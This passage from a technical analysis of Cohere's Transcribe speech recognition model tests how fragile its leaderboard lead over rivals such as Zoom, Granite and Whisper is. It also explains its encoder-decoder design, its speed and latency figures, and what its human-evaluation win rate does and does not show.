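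The **breakdown point** is the smallest share of test sets whose removal would reverse the order of the two models. To find it, Oh removes the leader's best set, then its next best, until the other model ties or passes it. A comparison fails if its breakdown point is 20 percent or lower. With eight sets, removing one is 12.5 percent and removing two is 25 percent, so a lead fails if removing one set is enough to erase it.

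Oh doesn't propose these as requirements for every model. A failure means the order is fragile and the developer should describe it more cautiously.

### How fragile the leaderboard was before Transcribe

Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards, including the Open ASR Leaderboard as it stood on 30 October 2025, five months before Cohere's release. The 20 models with the lowest average WER gave 190 pairs to compare. The results were:

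| Result for the Open ASR Leaderboard | Share of the 190 pairs |
|---|---|
| Failed on effect size | 30.00% |
| Failed on win rate | 34.74% |
| Failed on breakdown point | 32.11% |
| Failed at least one test | 45.79% |
| Differed significantly | 8.95% |

In almost half of the pairs, the model with the better average lacked at least one of the qualities that people tend to infer from a higher rank. Speech recognition was far from the worst of the ten leaderboards, whose rates ranged from 39 percent for a test of general knowledge to 75 percent for one version of a forecasting benchmark. At the time, first and second place on the Open ASR Leaderboard were 0.11 points apart, about twice Cohere's later lead over Zoom.

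For the last row of the table, Oh used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard check of whether one set of paired scores is consistently better than another. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring which model won, then compares the total rank of one model's wins with that of its losses. If two models are equally good, the totals should be similar. Oh counted a pair as significantly different if equally good models would produce a gap at least this large less than 5 percent of the time. Only 17 of the 190 pairs met that threshold.

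The 8.95 percent is low partly because the Wilcoxon test has little power to detect differences with only eight test sets. A model can win on seven of the eight and still fall short of significance if its one loss is of middling size. In Oh's study, the two leaderboards with only eight datasets had the lowest shares of significant pairs, at 7 and 9 percent, while the one with 57 datasets reached 75 percent.

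The number of sets doesn't explain the failures on the other three tests nearly as well. When Oh reran those tests on the general-knowledge benchmark with between 7 and 57 of its subjects, the share of fragile pairs was 30 percent with the fewest subjects and 39 percent with the most. Oh concludes that adding more tasks of a similar kind doesn't make a ranking more stable. Fragility on that benchmark was also greatest near the top, where developers claim first place. Among the best 10 models, 53 percent of pairs were fragile, compared with 20 percent among the best 60.

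### Transcribe under the same tests

Oh's data end before Transcribe came out, but the published scores are enough to run the same tests on it. Against Zoom, the eight differences are:

| AMI | Earnings22 | GigaSpeech | LibriSpeech clean | LibriSpeech other | SPGISpeech | TED-LIUM | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.88 | −1.31 | +0.28 | +0.38 | +0.44 | −1.49 | +0.73 | −0.50 |

The score differences between Transcribe and Zoom across the eight test sets have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1.11, so the effect size is about 0.05, a quarter of Oh's minimum. Transcribe wins on five of the eight sets, or 62.5 percent, and narrowly passes the win-rate test. It fails the breakdown-point test because removing AMI alone puts Zoom ahead.

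The same calculation for all six rivals gives:

| Rival | Effect size | Sets won | Removals that reverse the order | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 0.05 | 5 of 8 | 1 | effect size, breakdown point |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 0.09 | 6 of 8 | 1 | effect size, breakdown point |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 0.22 | 5 of 8 | 1 | breakdown point |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 0.33 | 4 of 8 | 2 | win rate |
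| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 0.27 | 4 of 8 | 1 | win rate, breakdown point |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 0.78 | 7 of 8 | 7 | none |

Only the lead over Whisper passes all three tests, and it does so easily. Whisper would come out ahead only if seven of the eight test sets were discarded, leaving SPGISpeech. In the Wilcoxon test, the ranks add up to 35 for Transcribe's wins over Whisper and 1 for its loss, a result that would occur less than 2 percent of the time between equal models. Against Zoom the totals are 19 and 17, which is not a significant difference. The leads over the other four rivals are not significant either.

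Transcribe's leads over Granite and ElevenLabs are fragile for different reasons. Granite loses to Transcribe on six sets, each time by less than a point, and makes up about three quarters of that ground with its 2.36-point win on Earnings22. Transcribe's average lead over ElevenLabs is four times its lead over Granite, but it comes from AMI, and each model wins four of the eight sets. These comparisons illustrate Oh's observation that the size of a gap doesn't determine how fragile it is.

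Zoom's and Cohere's models have different strengths, which nearly cancel out in the average. The 1.49-point gap on SPGISpeech amounts to something like 13,000 words, far too many to be due to chance, and Transcribe's advantage on AMI is probably just as real.

The tests also have flaws. A very large win on one test set can lower a model's effect size. Transcribe's largest win over Whisper, 7.80 points on AMI, raises the mean but raises the standard deviation even more. Without AMI, Transcribe's mean lead falls from 2.02 to 1.19 points, but the effect size rises from 0.78 to 0.97. The win rate ignores the size of each win, so Granite's 0.03-point win on VoxPopuli counts as much as its 2.36-point win on Earnings22. All three tests treat the two LibriSpeech sets as separate evidence, although a model that is good at one is nearly always good at the other.

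Oh acknowledges the broader limit that the tests cannot distinguish weak evidence from a deliberately varied benchmark. The leaderboard's organisers chose audiobooks, meetings and parliamentary speeches to cover different kinds of speech, and even an excellent model will rarely win on every test set. A failed test is therefore a reason to doubt that Transcribe is better than Zoom across the board, but not that it is a good model.

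### What the average is still useful for

Engineers have to choose a model and can't run a statistical study each time, so if they don't know what recordings they will get, the model with the lowest average is a sensible pick. Oh accepts this and objects only to calling that model "superior" because it has the lowest average. When the evidence is a narrow lead, Oh recommends a phrase such as "ranks first on this benchmark", preferably with the number of test sets won. By that standard, Cohere's claim to the top spot on the leaderboard was accurate, but its claim to outperform competitors needed the qualification "on average".

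The average works well for drawing up a shortlist. It clearly separates Transcribe from Whisper, and a newcomer in March 2026 could have used it to find half a dozen good models out of 86. It is much less useful for choosing among those few. A user who could pick the best of the seven models for each test set would have an average WER of 4.78 percent, 0.64 points lower than Transcribe's. That improvement is about twelve times the gain from choosing Transcribe over Zoom for every test set.

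Differences this small also matter less than practical constraints. A hospital that must keep recordings on its own computers can't use Zoom's or ElevenLabs' service, so its closest alternatives to Transcribe are Granite and Canary Qwen, and Canary Qwen can't transcribe patients who speak French. A firm that mostly transcribes earnings calls in English has reason to look at Zoom or Granite first, but Granite's results differ so much between the two sets of calls that the firm would need to try it on a few hours of its own recordings.

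## How the model works and how fast it is

Transcribe has an encoder that turns audio into internal features and a decoder that writes text from them. Cohere put more than 90 percent of the parameters in the encoder. This makes the model fast for its size, because the encoder runs once per clip while the decoder runs again for every word or piece of a word.

### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers that track air pressure over time. Transcribe takes in 16,000 of them for each second of audio. The software around the model converts recordings made at other rates and averages stereo channels into one, according to Cohere's model card.

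The software then computes a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers for how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. According to *CohereAsr*, Hugging Face's guide to running Transcribe in its Transformers library, the software measures the energy in 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window and starts a new window every 10 milliseconds. The bands follow the Mel scale, which separates low pitches more finely than high ones, much as human hearing does. The software takes logarithms of the energy values to keep loud sounds from masking quiet ones.

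The encoder is a Fast-Conformer, a neural network designed for speech. It combines convolution, which relates each moment to its neighbours, with attention, which relates each moment to every other in the clip. Convolution suits short patterns such as a single consonant, while attention can use a clear word late in a sentence to help identify a mumbled one earlier. Attention's computation grows with the square of the clip's length, so a Fast-Conformer first shortens the sequence of moments. Transcribe shortens it eightfold, according to OpenVoiceOS's *Cohere Transcribe 2B*, the page for a converted copy of the model. This reduces the number of pairs that attention must compare by a factor of 64.

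For a 30-second clip, the stages produce the following:

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Waveform | 480,000 numbers |
| Log-Mel spectrogram | 3,000 time steps with 128 numbers each |
| Encoder | 375 time steps with 1,024 numbers each |
| Decoder | roughly 100 tokens of text |

Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the decoder has a vocabulary of 16,384 of them. At each step it combines the encoder's output with the tokens written so far and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the simplest setting, the software takes the likeliest token, adds it to the text and runs the decoder again, until the decoder produces an end marker. The probability of a whole transcript is therefore a product:

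P(text | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | audio, token 1) × P(token 3 | audio, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Because each probability depends on the earlier tokens, the model can choose between words that sound the same. For example, "there" is much more likely than "their" after "over".

The software cuts recordings longer than about half a minute into chunks of at most 35 seconds. To avoid cutting through a word, it looks for the quietest point in a five-second stretch before each limit and cuts there. It then joins the transcripts of the chunks.

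### Why a small decoder saves time

A graphics processor can work on all parts of a clip in the encoder at the same time. The decoder can't write the tenth token until it has written the ninth, so its steps add up:

Total time = encoder time + number of tokens × time per decoder step

*Aligner-Encoders* (2025) timed a small model of this type on 11.5-second clips. The encoder took 32 milliseconds and each decoder step took 8.5, so a transcript of 100 tokens took 32 + 850 = 882 milliseconds, 96 percent of it in the decoder. Tracking several candidate transcripts at once took 3.5 of the 8.5 milliseconds. Without that, the decoder would still take 94 percent of the time. The paper proposes a different design without this bottleneck.

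Transcribe's decoder has only eight layers. Based on the dimensions that Hugging Face lists, it has about 170 million parameters, including the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. That is about 8 percent of the model, which is consistent with Cohere's figure of more than 90 percent for the encoder. If the encoder's and decoder's sizes were swapped, each new token would have to pass through about 1.9 billion parameters, 11 times as many.

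Cohere cites an NVIDIA experiment as a precedent. In *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models*, Żelasko, Dhawan and colleagues (2025) found that the decoder took up most of the computing time of NVIDIA's Canary-1B model. They removed 20 of the decoder's 24 layers. This made the model less accurate, especially at translation, so they added eight layers to the encoder.

| Version of Canary-1B | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Parameters | RTFx |
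|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 24 | 1,018 million | 345 |
| Small decoder | 24 | 4 | 680 million | 1,097 |
| Small decoder, larger encoder | 32 | 4 | 882 million | 992 |

Removing 338 million parameters from the decoder more than tripled the model's speed, while adding 202 million to the encoder reduced it by only a tenth. Trained with the same amount of compute, the final version matched the original's 6.5 percent word error rate on the Open ASR Leaderboard.

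Speed depends on the encoder as well as the size of the decoder. OpenAI made a similar cut to the decoder of Whisper Large v3 to produce its Turbo version, but RTFx on the leaderboard rose only from 146 to 200. Among models with decoders that write one token at a time, Srivastav and colleagues report an average RTFx of 758 for those with Conformer-type encoders and 201 for those with Whisper's. One likely reason is that Whisper's encoder processes a full 30-second window even if the clip lasts three seconds.

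### Rivals built on language models

Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and IBM's Granite use a pretrained language model as the decoder. Their developers started with a network that had already learned grammar and vocabulary from large amounts of text, then trained it to accept audio. Cohere acknowledges that this approach makes a speech model cheaper to train, but argues that it makes the finished model slower and more expensive to run, because every token has to pass through the language model.

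Timings of another model of this kind support the argument. In *X-AuT* (2026), researchers tried to speed up a speech recognizer based on a language model by shrinking its encoder. On an NVIDIA data-centre processor, the encoder took only 88 of the 1,672 milliseconds needed to process an average clip. Removing four of its 18 layers cut the total time by 2.6 percent.

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 2.5B both use a language model as the decoder, but Canary Qwen's RTFx of 418 is nearly three times that of Qwen3-ASR. Canary Qwen is also faster than the original Canary 1B, which has a conventional 24-layer decoder and an RTFx of 235. A language model adds work to each step, but the encoder, the sequence length and the quality of the code also affect speed.

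Developers can ease this bottleneck by using a small decoder, as Cohere did, or by reducing the number of steps. ParaASR, a model from July 2026, predicts several tokens at a time and then verifies them. *ParaASR* (2026) reports that the model processed 30-second clips at about 190 times real time, faster than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on the same equipment, even though ParaASR's decoder has 4 billion parameters.

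### Training

Cohere trained both parts of Transcribe from scratch on half a million hours of recordings paired with transcripts, the equivalent of 57 years of continuous audio. In training, the model receives a recording and the correct text up to some point, and has to predict the next token. Cohere used cross-entropy, the standard penalty for this task:

Penalty = −log P(correct token | audio, earlier correct tokens)

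The penalty is 0.11 (using natural logarithms) if the model gives the correct token a probability of 90 percent, and 2.30 if it gives it 10 percent. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty.

The architecture and the penalty are conventional, and Cohere says it spent most of its development effort on the data. Its staff examined the model's errors over several rounds and then added synthetic data. They also filtered parts of the data with an internal cleaning program. Cohere doesn't describe the synthetic data or say which errors it was meant to correct.

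Żelasko and colleagues suggest that a smaller decoder may cope less well with wrong labels in its training data. When they trained the version of Canary with four decoder layers, some poor machine translations in the data made training unstable. The original version, with 24 decoder layers, had trained on the same data without any trouble that its developers noticed.

Cohere also mixed background noise into the training recordings, at signal-to-noise ratios of 0 to 30 decibels:

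Signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

At 30 decibels the speech is a thousand times as powerful as the noise, so the noise is barely noticeable. At 0 decibels the two are equally powerful, as in a loud restaurant. The noise contained no speech, so this training doesn't directly prepare the model for other people talking in the background.

Cohere built the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with small units and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare names take several. If a character is missing from the vocabulary, the model can represent it in bytes, the units in which computers store text, which helps it cover Chinese, Japanese and Korean with about 16,000 tokens. A small vocabulary keeps the decoder small because every token needs its own entries in the conversion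 tables.

Some public speech collections have transcripts without capitals or punctuation. Mixing these with punctuated transcripts without labeling them would have taught the model two conflicting styles, so Cohere added a punctuation setting to the prompt, the short series of tokens that the decoder receives before it starts generating text. The model learned to follow this setting, which let Cohere train on both kinds of transcript and lets users turn punctuation off.

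Cohere gives neither the method nor the result of its check for overlap between the training audio and the test recordings.

### Speed on the leaderboard

Srivastav and colleagues ran all the open models on an A100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. When a batch of 64 clips didn't fit, they reduced it to 48, 32, 16 or fewer. A model that needs a lot of memory per clip may therefore get a lower RTFx partly because it processes fewer clips at once.

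The last two columns are calculated from the organisers' RTFx figures.

| Model | Decoder | RTFx | Transcribe's speed relative to it | Computing time for 1,000 hours of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | small Transformer | 525 | – | 1.9 hours |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | language model | 418 | 1.3 times | 2.4 hours |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | language model | 280 | 1.9 times | 3.6 hours |
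| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | language model | 148 | 3.5 times | 6.8 hours |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Transformer | 146 | 3.6 times | 6.8 hours |

Transcribe is more than three times as fast as Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and Whisper, so Cohere's "up to three times" understates its lead over them. But the announcement's unqualified "three times higher" isn't true in general. Transcribe is only 1.9 times as fast as an older Granite model (RTFx 271) that also has 2 billion parameters, and its lead over Canary Qwen is even smaller.

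Cohere made a stronger claim in its announcement, which VentureBeat quoted. It wrote that Transcribe sustains "best-in-class throughput" among models with more than 1 billion parameters. In Cohere's accompanying chart, as The Decoder describes it, Transcribe is the fastest of a handful of such models and Canary Qwen comes second. NVIDIA has two models of about the same size that are faster:

- Parakeet CTC 1.1B has an RTFx of 2,730, more than five times Transcribe's. Its WER is 7.40 percent.
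- Canary 1B v2 has an RTFx of 749 and a WER of 7.15 percent. Despite its name it has about 978 million parameters, according to López, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages*, so it narrowly misses Cohere's cut-off.

Parakeet CTC 1.1B is above the cut-off, so the claim is wrong if it refers to speed alone. It is right if the class consists of models about as accurate as Transcribe. The organisers' table includes the ten models with the lowest average WER, and none of those below 6 percent has a higher RTFx than Transcribe.

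The Parakeet models are fast because they don't use a Transformer decoder. A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) decoder chooses a token or a blank for every time step of the encoder's output at once, and the software then merges repeats and deletes the blanks. A CTC decoder can't take earlier words into account, which helps explain why the best CTC model ranked only 34th for accuracy. A TDT (token-and-duration transducer) decoder does use earlier tokens, but it is still fast because each step takes little computation and it predicts how far ahead in the audio to jump. The best TDT model ranked tenth for accuracy.

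### The Pareto frontier

In the same announcement, Cohere wrote that Transcribe "extends the Pareto frontier", the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and speed. The frontier covers only open models because the leaderboard has no speed figures for closed services.

Srivastav and colleagues print both figures for 19 open models. These seven are enough to show the pattern:

| Model | WER (%) | RTFx | Beaten on both by |
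|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 | 525 | none |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 5.52 | 280 | Cohere Transcribe |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63 | 418 | Cohere Transcribe |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05 | 3,390 | none |
| NVIDIA Canary 1B v2 | 7.15 | 749 | Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40 | 2,730 | Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC Large | 8.96 | 6,400 | none |

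Cohere's statement about the frontier is correct. Before Transcribe's release, Granite and Canary Qwen were on the frontier because Granite was more accurate and Canary Qwen was faster. Transcribe replaced them by beating each on both measures. It is much faster than Granite, but its accuracy lead over Granite is small and fragile.

The cut-off at 1 billion parameters leaves out the most important alternative, Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, which has less than a third as many parameters as Transcribe and is 6.5 times as fast, but makes 12 percent more errors. For an English archive of 1,000 hours, Parakeet would save about 1.6 hours of computing on an A100. It would make about 57,000 more errors in 9 million words, assuming 150 words a minute and recordings similar to the leaderboard's. Most users would probably accept the extra computing time for a single archive of that size, but a company that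 processes millions of hours or has to use weak hardware might not.

Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 transcribes only English. Its successor covers 25 languages, with an RTFx of 3,330 and an English WER of 6.32 percent.

### Throughput and waiting time

According to VentureBeat, Cohere built Transcribe to compete on latency, the delay before a user gets a transcript back, among other things. The RTFx of 525 measures throughput in large batches, not latency.

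Timings of Transcribe's Arabic version show how different the two can be. Cohere made that version by training Transcribe further on Arabic speech, and its size and type of architecture are the same. The author of *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026), who was developing a rival Arabic system, ran it on an older NVIDIA workstation processor, the Quadro RTX 6000:

| Recordings | Clips processed together | RTFx |
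|---|---|---|
| Call-centre audio, about 23 seconds per clip | 1 | 15 |
| Call-centre audio, about 23 seconds per clip | 16 | 80 |
| Emirati speech, about 4 seconds per clip | 16 | 157 |
| Emirati speech, about 4 seconds per clip | 32 | 222 |

On the call-centre audio, a single 23-second clip took about 1.5 seconds to transcribe, and a batch of 16 took about 4.6 seconds. Batching therefore increased throughput more than fivefold, but a user whose clip was in the batch could wait three times as long.

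Batching helps Transcribe so much because a single clip leaves most of the processor idle while the decoder writes one token at a time. On the same audio, batching raised the speed of NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron 0.6B only from 131 to 183. Its lead over Cohere's model fell from nearly nine times the speed on single clips to 2.3 times in batches of 16. The author ran both models with their standard code and optimised only the rival system, so specialists could probably improve on these figures.

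The speed ranking of models can also change when they process clips one at a time. López and colleagues timed several of Transcribe's rivals this way, but not Transcribe itself, using recordings in seven languages on a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3090.

| Model | Leaderboard RTFx, batches of up to 64 | RTFx one clip at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 3,330 | 151.7 |
| Canary 1B v2 | 749 | 20.1 |
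| Whisper Large v3 | 146 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 148 | 10.0 |

The hardware and recordings differ between the columns, so only the ratios within each column are comparable. Canary 1B v2 is five times as fast as Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on the leaderboard, but only twice as fast on single clips. Transcribe's 3.5-fold advantage over Qwen3-ASR-1.7B may also shrink on single clips. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for speech recorded at a distance, measures speed on single clips, which is closer to what an individual user experiences.

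A single user can benefit from high throughput when transcribing a long recording, because the software can cut it into chunks and process them as a batch. Cohere's model card links to an independent program that transcribed 18 minutes of audio in 2.36 seconds, or about 460 times real time.

Live captions depend on other delays. A streaming system, which transcribes while someone is still talking, collects a short chunk of sound before it starts to process it. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting delay:

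Effective delay ≈ waiting time built into the system + length of the chunk / RTFx

With half-second chunks and a built-in wait of half a second, the delay is 0.55 seconds at an RTFx of 10 and 0.501 seconds at an RTFx of 500. Making the model 50 times as fast saves only about a twentieth of a second, because the user mostly waits for the chunk to fill. A real product has further delays. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on a set of Kenyan speech recognizers, reports a batch speed of 208 times real time and lists several of these delays, including network transport, starting up the processor and recognising that the speaker has finished.

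Cohere Transcribe isn't built for streaming. Sherpa-onnx, a toolkit for running speech models on many kinds of device, lists its converted copy of the model as offline and non-streaming. A developer could feed the model short chunks of audio, but the encoder would have less context for each one.

### Serving many users at once

A company that runs its own transcription service receives clips of different lengths at unpredictable times. Cohere recommends handling them with vLLM, an open-source program that serves language models to many users. vLLM adds new requests to a batch as earlier ones finish, instead of waiting for the whole batch to finish.

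Before Cohere's changes, vLLM padded all audio to a fixed length before the encoder processed it. If three users sent clips of 3, 5 and 30 seconds and vLLM padded each to 30 seconds, the encoder would process 90 seconds of input for 38 seconds of sound, wasting 58 percent of its work. Żelasko and colleagues found similar waste in training, where padding every clip to 40 seconds meant that 57 percent of the audio input was padding.

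Cohere made two main changes:

- It rewrote the scheduler, the part of vLLM that decides what runs when, so that the encoder can handle clips of different lengths at the same time.
- It changed how the program passes data between the two parts of the model. The encoder still needs a little padding, because its convolutions work on rectangular blocks of data. The program now removes that padding afterwards and packs the features tightly for the decoder.

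Cohere says these changes gave Transcribe up to twice the throughput, but doesn't say what mix of clips it used to measure this. The comparison is with vLLM before the changes, so it would be wrong to double the leaderboard's 525. Cohere contributed the code to vLLM, and developers of similar speech models can use it too.

Even with this software, speed depends heavily on the equipment and workload. A team that adapted vLLM to Huawei's Ascend processors reports in its guide to Cohere Transcribe that the March model took 47 seconds to transcribe 100 Arabic clips totaling 440 seconds. That is an RTFx of 9.4, less than a fiftieth of the leaderboard's figure. The clips averaged only 4.4 seconds, so the fixed time needed to handle each request probably reduced the speed considerably. The team advises users to test short clips, long clips and simultaneous requests separately before choosing a configuration.

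Transcribe can also run without a graphics processor. In *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go*, the Arabic version reached an RTFx of 9.2 on clips of a few seconds, using an Intel server processor with 16 threads. At that rate, an hour of audio takes about six and a half minutes, fast enough for a small office to transcribe its meetings overnight.

### Limits in everyday use

The user has to specify a language because the decoder's prompt includes it. Someone with recordings in several languages therefore needs another program to identify the language of each one first. Cohere has seen the model handle speech that switches between English and another language mid-sentence, but didn't train it to do so and warns in the model card that results are inconsistent.

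Transcribe lacks timestamps partly because of its design. CTC and TDT decoders produce each token at a particular point in the audio, and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 provides word-level timestamps as standard. Transcribe's decoder can draw on the whole clip for every token, so its output doesn't include times. A subtitler would need a second program to align the words with the audio.

Transcribe doesn't label speakers either. Call centres often record the agent and the customer on separate channels, but the software averages these into one. A user who wants to keep the speakers apart has to split the channels and transcribe each separately. Because the model is open-weight, other developers can add missing features. syvai, for example, has published a modified version for speaker labels and timestamps.

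The model tends to write words for silence or background noise, which Cohere says is common among models with this kind of decoder. Training with added noise doesn't necessarily fix this, because it teaches the model to find words in noisy speech, not to recognise when there are none. The leaderboard hardly penalises the problem because its clips contain speech. But in a recording of a real meeting with long pauses, invented sentences could end up in the minutes, so the speech-detection filter Cohere recommends is important.

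Cohere's online interface also limits files to 25 megabytes, according to Cohere's documentation. That is about 13 minutes of uncompressed audio at the model's sampling rate, so users with longer recordings have to compress them, split them, or run the model themselves.

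## What the 61 percent win rate in human evaluation shows

Cohere also asked human annotators to compare Transcribe's output with that of other models, because WER doesn't measure which transcript people would rather read. The annotators preferred Transcribe 61 percent of the time, on average across those models.

### How the comparison worked

Cohere gave trained annotators pairs of transcripts, one from Transcribe and one from a rival, and asked which they preferred. It describes the recordings as real-world audio. The annotators were to judge mainly whether a transcript preserved the meaning, but also whether it avoided invented text, got names right, kept to the speaker's exact words and had appropriate formatting. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no overall preference. (Oh's win rate, by contrast, counts test sets.)

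Putting meaning first can reverse the order that WER gives. Suppose a doctor says "the patient has no known allergies":

| Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: "The patient has known allergies." | one deletion | 17% |
| Model B: "Patient has no known allergy." | one deletion, one substitution | 33% |

Model A has half the WER, but its one error could harm the patient. An annotator following Cohere's instructions would pick model B.

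Some of Cohere's criteria conflict. Exact wording requires keeping a speaker's repetitions, while coherence and usability favour dropping them. Cohere doesn't say how annotators were to settle such cases.

A win rate also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A transcript that wins because of a comma counts as much as one that wins because the other transcript left out the word "no". When Cohere released the Arabic version in July 2026, it published ratings of Arabic transcripts on a scale of 1 to 5, as The Decoder reported. Ratings can show that two transcripts are almost equally good, or that both are bad.

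### Results against Whisper and Granite

Cohere published the results for individual opponents as a chart. The website gmagazine gives two of the figures, win rates of 64 percent against Whisper Large v3 and 78 percent against IBM's Granite 4.0 1B Speech.

Both win rates are above 61 percent, so the remaining opponents must have done better against Transcribe on average. If the 61 percent is a plain mean and there were four opponents, Transcribe's average win rate against the other two was 51 percent. If there were eight opponents, as in Cohere's leaderboard table, it averaged 58 percent against the other six.

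Granite did worse than Whisper in the human evaluation, which is surprising because Granite trails Transcribe by only 0.10 points of WER, while Whisper trails by 2.02. A rough calculation gives the win rates to expect if annotators had simply picked the transcript with fewer wrong words. It assumes 20-word clips, with errors scattered at random at each model's leaderboard rate. The lower figure in each range counts a tie as half a win, and the higher one leaves ties out.

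| Opponent | Opponent's WER (%) | Win rate expected from WER (%) | Reported win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44 | 59–63 | 64 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 5.52 | 50–51 | 78 |

Cohere Transcribe's win rate against Whisper is about what the error rates predict, though the prediction depends on clip length and rises to just over 70 percent for clips of 100 words. The predicted win rate against Granite stays near 51 percent even at that length, so something other than the leaderboard's word errors must account for most of the Granite result.

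### Why annotators may have marked Granite down

One possible explanation is formatting. Transcribe writes punctuation and capitals by default, which Granite may not have done. The leaderboard's normalizer strips both before scoring, but annotators see the difference.

IBM's model card, *Granite-4.0-1b-speech* (2026), doesn't mention punctuation or capitals among the model's capabilities. The card for the next version, *Granite-Speech-4.1-2B*, lists them as an addition and says that users have to request them with a different prompt. It says the standard prompt, which the older card also recommends, produces "raw transcripts". If Cohere used that prompt, annotators probably compared Transcribe's punctuated, capitalized sentences with unpunctuated lower-case text.

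This isn't certain. IBM's *Granite Speech* documentation page calls the newer model's punctuation and capitalization "improved", which suggests that the older model may have produced some. Cohere doesn't say which prompt it used.

Formatting could easily decide most comparisons between two accurate models. If errors fell at random, a model with a WER of 5.42 percent would get every word right in 57 percent of ten-word sentences. When both models get every word right, judges can only compare formatting. Marking Granite down for missing punctuation would be fair, since Cohere's instructions asked for appropriate formatting and most readers want full stops. But the 78 percent would then be a poor guide to which model transcribes words more accurately, and a user could close much of the gap by adding punctuation with a second program.

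Granite may also be weaker on unfamiliar recordings than its leaderboard average suggests. IBM's list of training data includes four of the leaderboard's seven datasets: AMI, Earnings22, LibriSpeech and VoxPopuli. Averaging the scores separately for the datasets on and off that list gives:

| Average WER (%) | Cohere Transcribe | IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | OpenAI Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
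| Five test sets from datasets on IBM's list | 5.70 | 5.41 | 8.54 |
| Three test sets from other datasets | 4.97 | 5.71 | 5.61 |

On the three test sets from other datasets, Granite makes slightly more errors than Whisper. If the annotators' recordings were also unlike Granite's training data, word errors alone could have given Granite a result similar to Whisper's, and formatting could account for the rest. Three test sets are too few to be confident of this, and Cohere doesn't say whether it trained Transcribe on those datasets.

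### What Cohere doesn't report

Neither the announcement nor the model card that Cohere published with it states:

- how many recordings and comparisons there were, or how long the clips were;
- how many annotators took part, how many judged each pair and how often they agreed;
- whether annotators could call a tie, and how Cohere counted ties;
- whether they knew which model had written which transcript;
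- who chose the recordings, and how;
- which settings Cohere used for the rival models;
- any margin of error.

The number of comparisons determines how much of a result could be luck. For a win rate p from n independent comparisons, the usual 95 percent margin is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.61, this gives:

| Comparisons | Margin (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 51–71% |
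| 400 | 5 | 56–66% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 58–64% |

Even with only 100 comparisons, luck alone would be unlikely to explain the overall preference for Transcribe. But the 61 percent win rate would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 percent, nearly a draw, to 71 percent, a clear win. The margins for individual opponents are wider. If Cohere had divided 1,000 comparisons equally among eight opponents, each would have had 125, and the 64 percent win rate against Whisper would have a margin of about 8 points.

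The formula also assumes that each comparison is a separate piece of evidence. Clips from one recording share a speaker, a microphone and a topic, so a model that does well on one will tend to do well on the next. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of comparisons:

Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of clips per recording and r is the correlation between results from the same recording. If 1,000 comparisons came from 50 recordings with 20 clips each, a correlation of only 0.1 would make them equivalent to 345 independent comparisons. The margin of error would grow from 3 percentage points to 5.

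Ties could matter just as much, because two good models often write the same words. If annotators preferred Transcribe in 43 of 100 comparisons, preferred the rival in 27 and saw no difference in 30, the win rate would be 61 percent with ties left out, 58 percent with each tie counted as half a win, and 43 percent with only outright wins counted. Cohere probably didn't use the last method, since it treats 50 percent as the point of no preference in its caption. Even so, readers can't tell from the 61 percent how often annotators saw a difference between the models.

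Knowing which transcript came from the sponsor's model can influence annotators, so researchers normally hide the names and shuffle the order. That may not have been enough here, because if Granite's transcripts were all in lower case, an annotator would have learned to recognise them after a few clips.

The win rate also depends on the choice of recordings. Transcribe tends to write words for background noise, and Cohere told annotators to penalise invented text. They could do so only if the recordings included pauses and noise, and hadn't been trimmed to continuous speech.

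### Other languages

Cohere also ran human evaluations against open-source rivals in some of the other 13 languages, and calls the results strong. In three of these languages, annotators preferred the rivals on average. Enterprise DNA's *Cohere Transcribe Tops ASR Charts. And It's Free* gives Transcribe's win rates as 44 percent in German and 48 percent in both Spanish and Portuguese. The article counts three weak languages out of fourteen, but Cohere's chart covers only some of the fourteen, so Transcribe could also be weak in some of the untested languages.

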